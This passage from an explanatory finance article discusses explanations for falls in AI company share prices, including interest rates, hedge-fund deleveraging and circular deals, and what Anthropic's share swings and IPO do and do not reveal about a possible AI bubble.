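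The Bank of England blamed repeated changes in what investors expected AI companies to earn, along with uncertainty about how quickly data centers would open. It also pointed to higher interest rates, which can lower share prices even if expectations for AI don't change. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% cuts the present value of $100 of profit due in ten years from $38.55 to $35.22, or about 9%. AI companies are especially sensitive to higher rates because investors expect so much of their profit to come years from now.

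Some hedge funds also made the falls worse by selling shares to reduce their borrowing. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall 20%, it holds $160 of shares and still owes $100, so only $60 is its own. To bring its debt back down to the amount of its own money, it has to sell $40 of shares, a quarter of what it has left, and repay $40 of the loan. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and more funds have to sell.

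Circular deals are not the main cause in any of these explanations, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed. The deals may have added to investors' doubts about AI earnings, since they make it harder to tell how much demand would survive without suppliers' help. The Bank of England also found that lower-rated AI borrowers were paying more interest relative to safer borrowers. This is more direct evidence of concern about debt than a fall in share prices, because lenders care mainly about whether they will be repaid.

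### What share prices and the IPO can show

Neither a sharp fall nor a recovery in a share price proves that the shares were mispriced. On 23 November Morningstar estimated that Anthropic's stock was worth $92. Later that week the shares fell as low as $73.85, about 20% below the estimate, and on 3 December they closed at $119.68, 30% above it. If Morningstar was right, the stock went from underpriced to overpriced in less than two weeks, although Anthropic published no new quarterly results in that time.

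A bubble can also end without a crash. If Anthropic's share price stayed flat while its revenue doubled, its valuation would fall from 32 to 16 times revenue, and investors who had paid too much might never notice. Wang and Chen cite research on past booms which found that a steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lead to poor returns on average.

The IPO is similarly ambiguous evidence. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called it "a critical step in reassuring the market" but said it was only the beginning. Buyers could examine Anthropic's accounts, but internet companies also sold shares easily in the late 1990s. Wang and Chen treat a surge of new share sales as a possible warning sign.

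The IPO also included so few of Anthropic's shares that a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for all of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would give investors another large AI lab to buy and make it harder for scarcity alone to support Anthropic's price.

The IPO matters more for the risk from borrowing. It gave Anthropic about $91.6 billion that it never has to repay, which makes it less likely to default on its computing contracts even if investors overpaid for the shares. Those investors would bear much of the loss from overpaying, while Amazon and Anthropic's other suppliers would still benefit from the cash.
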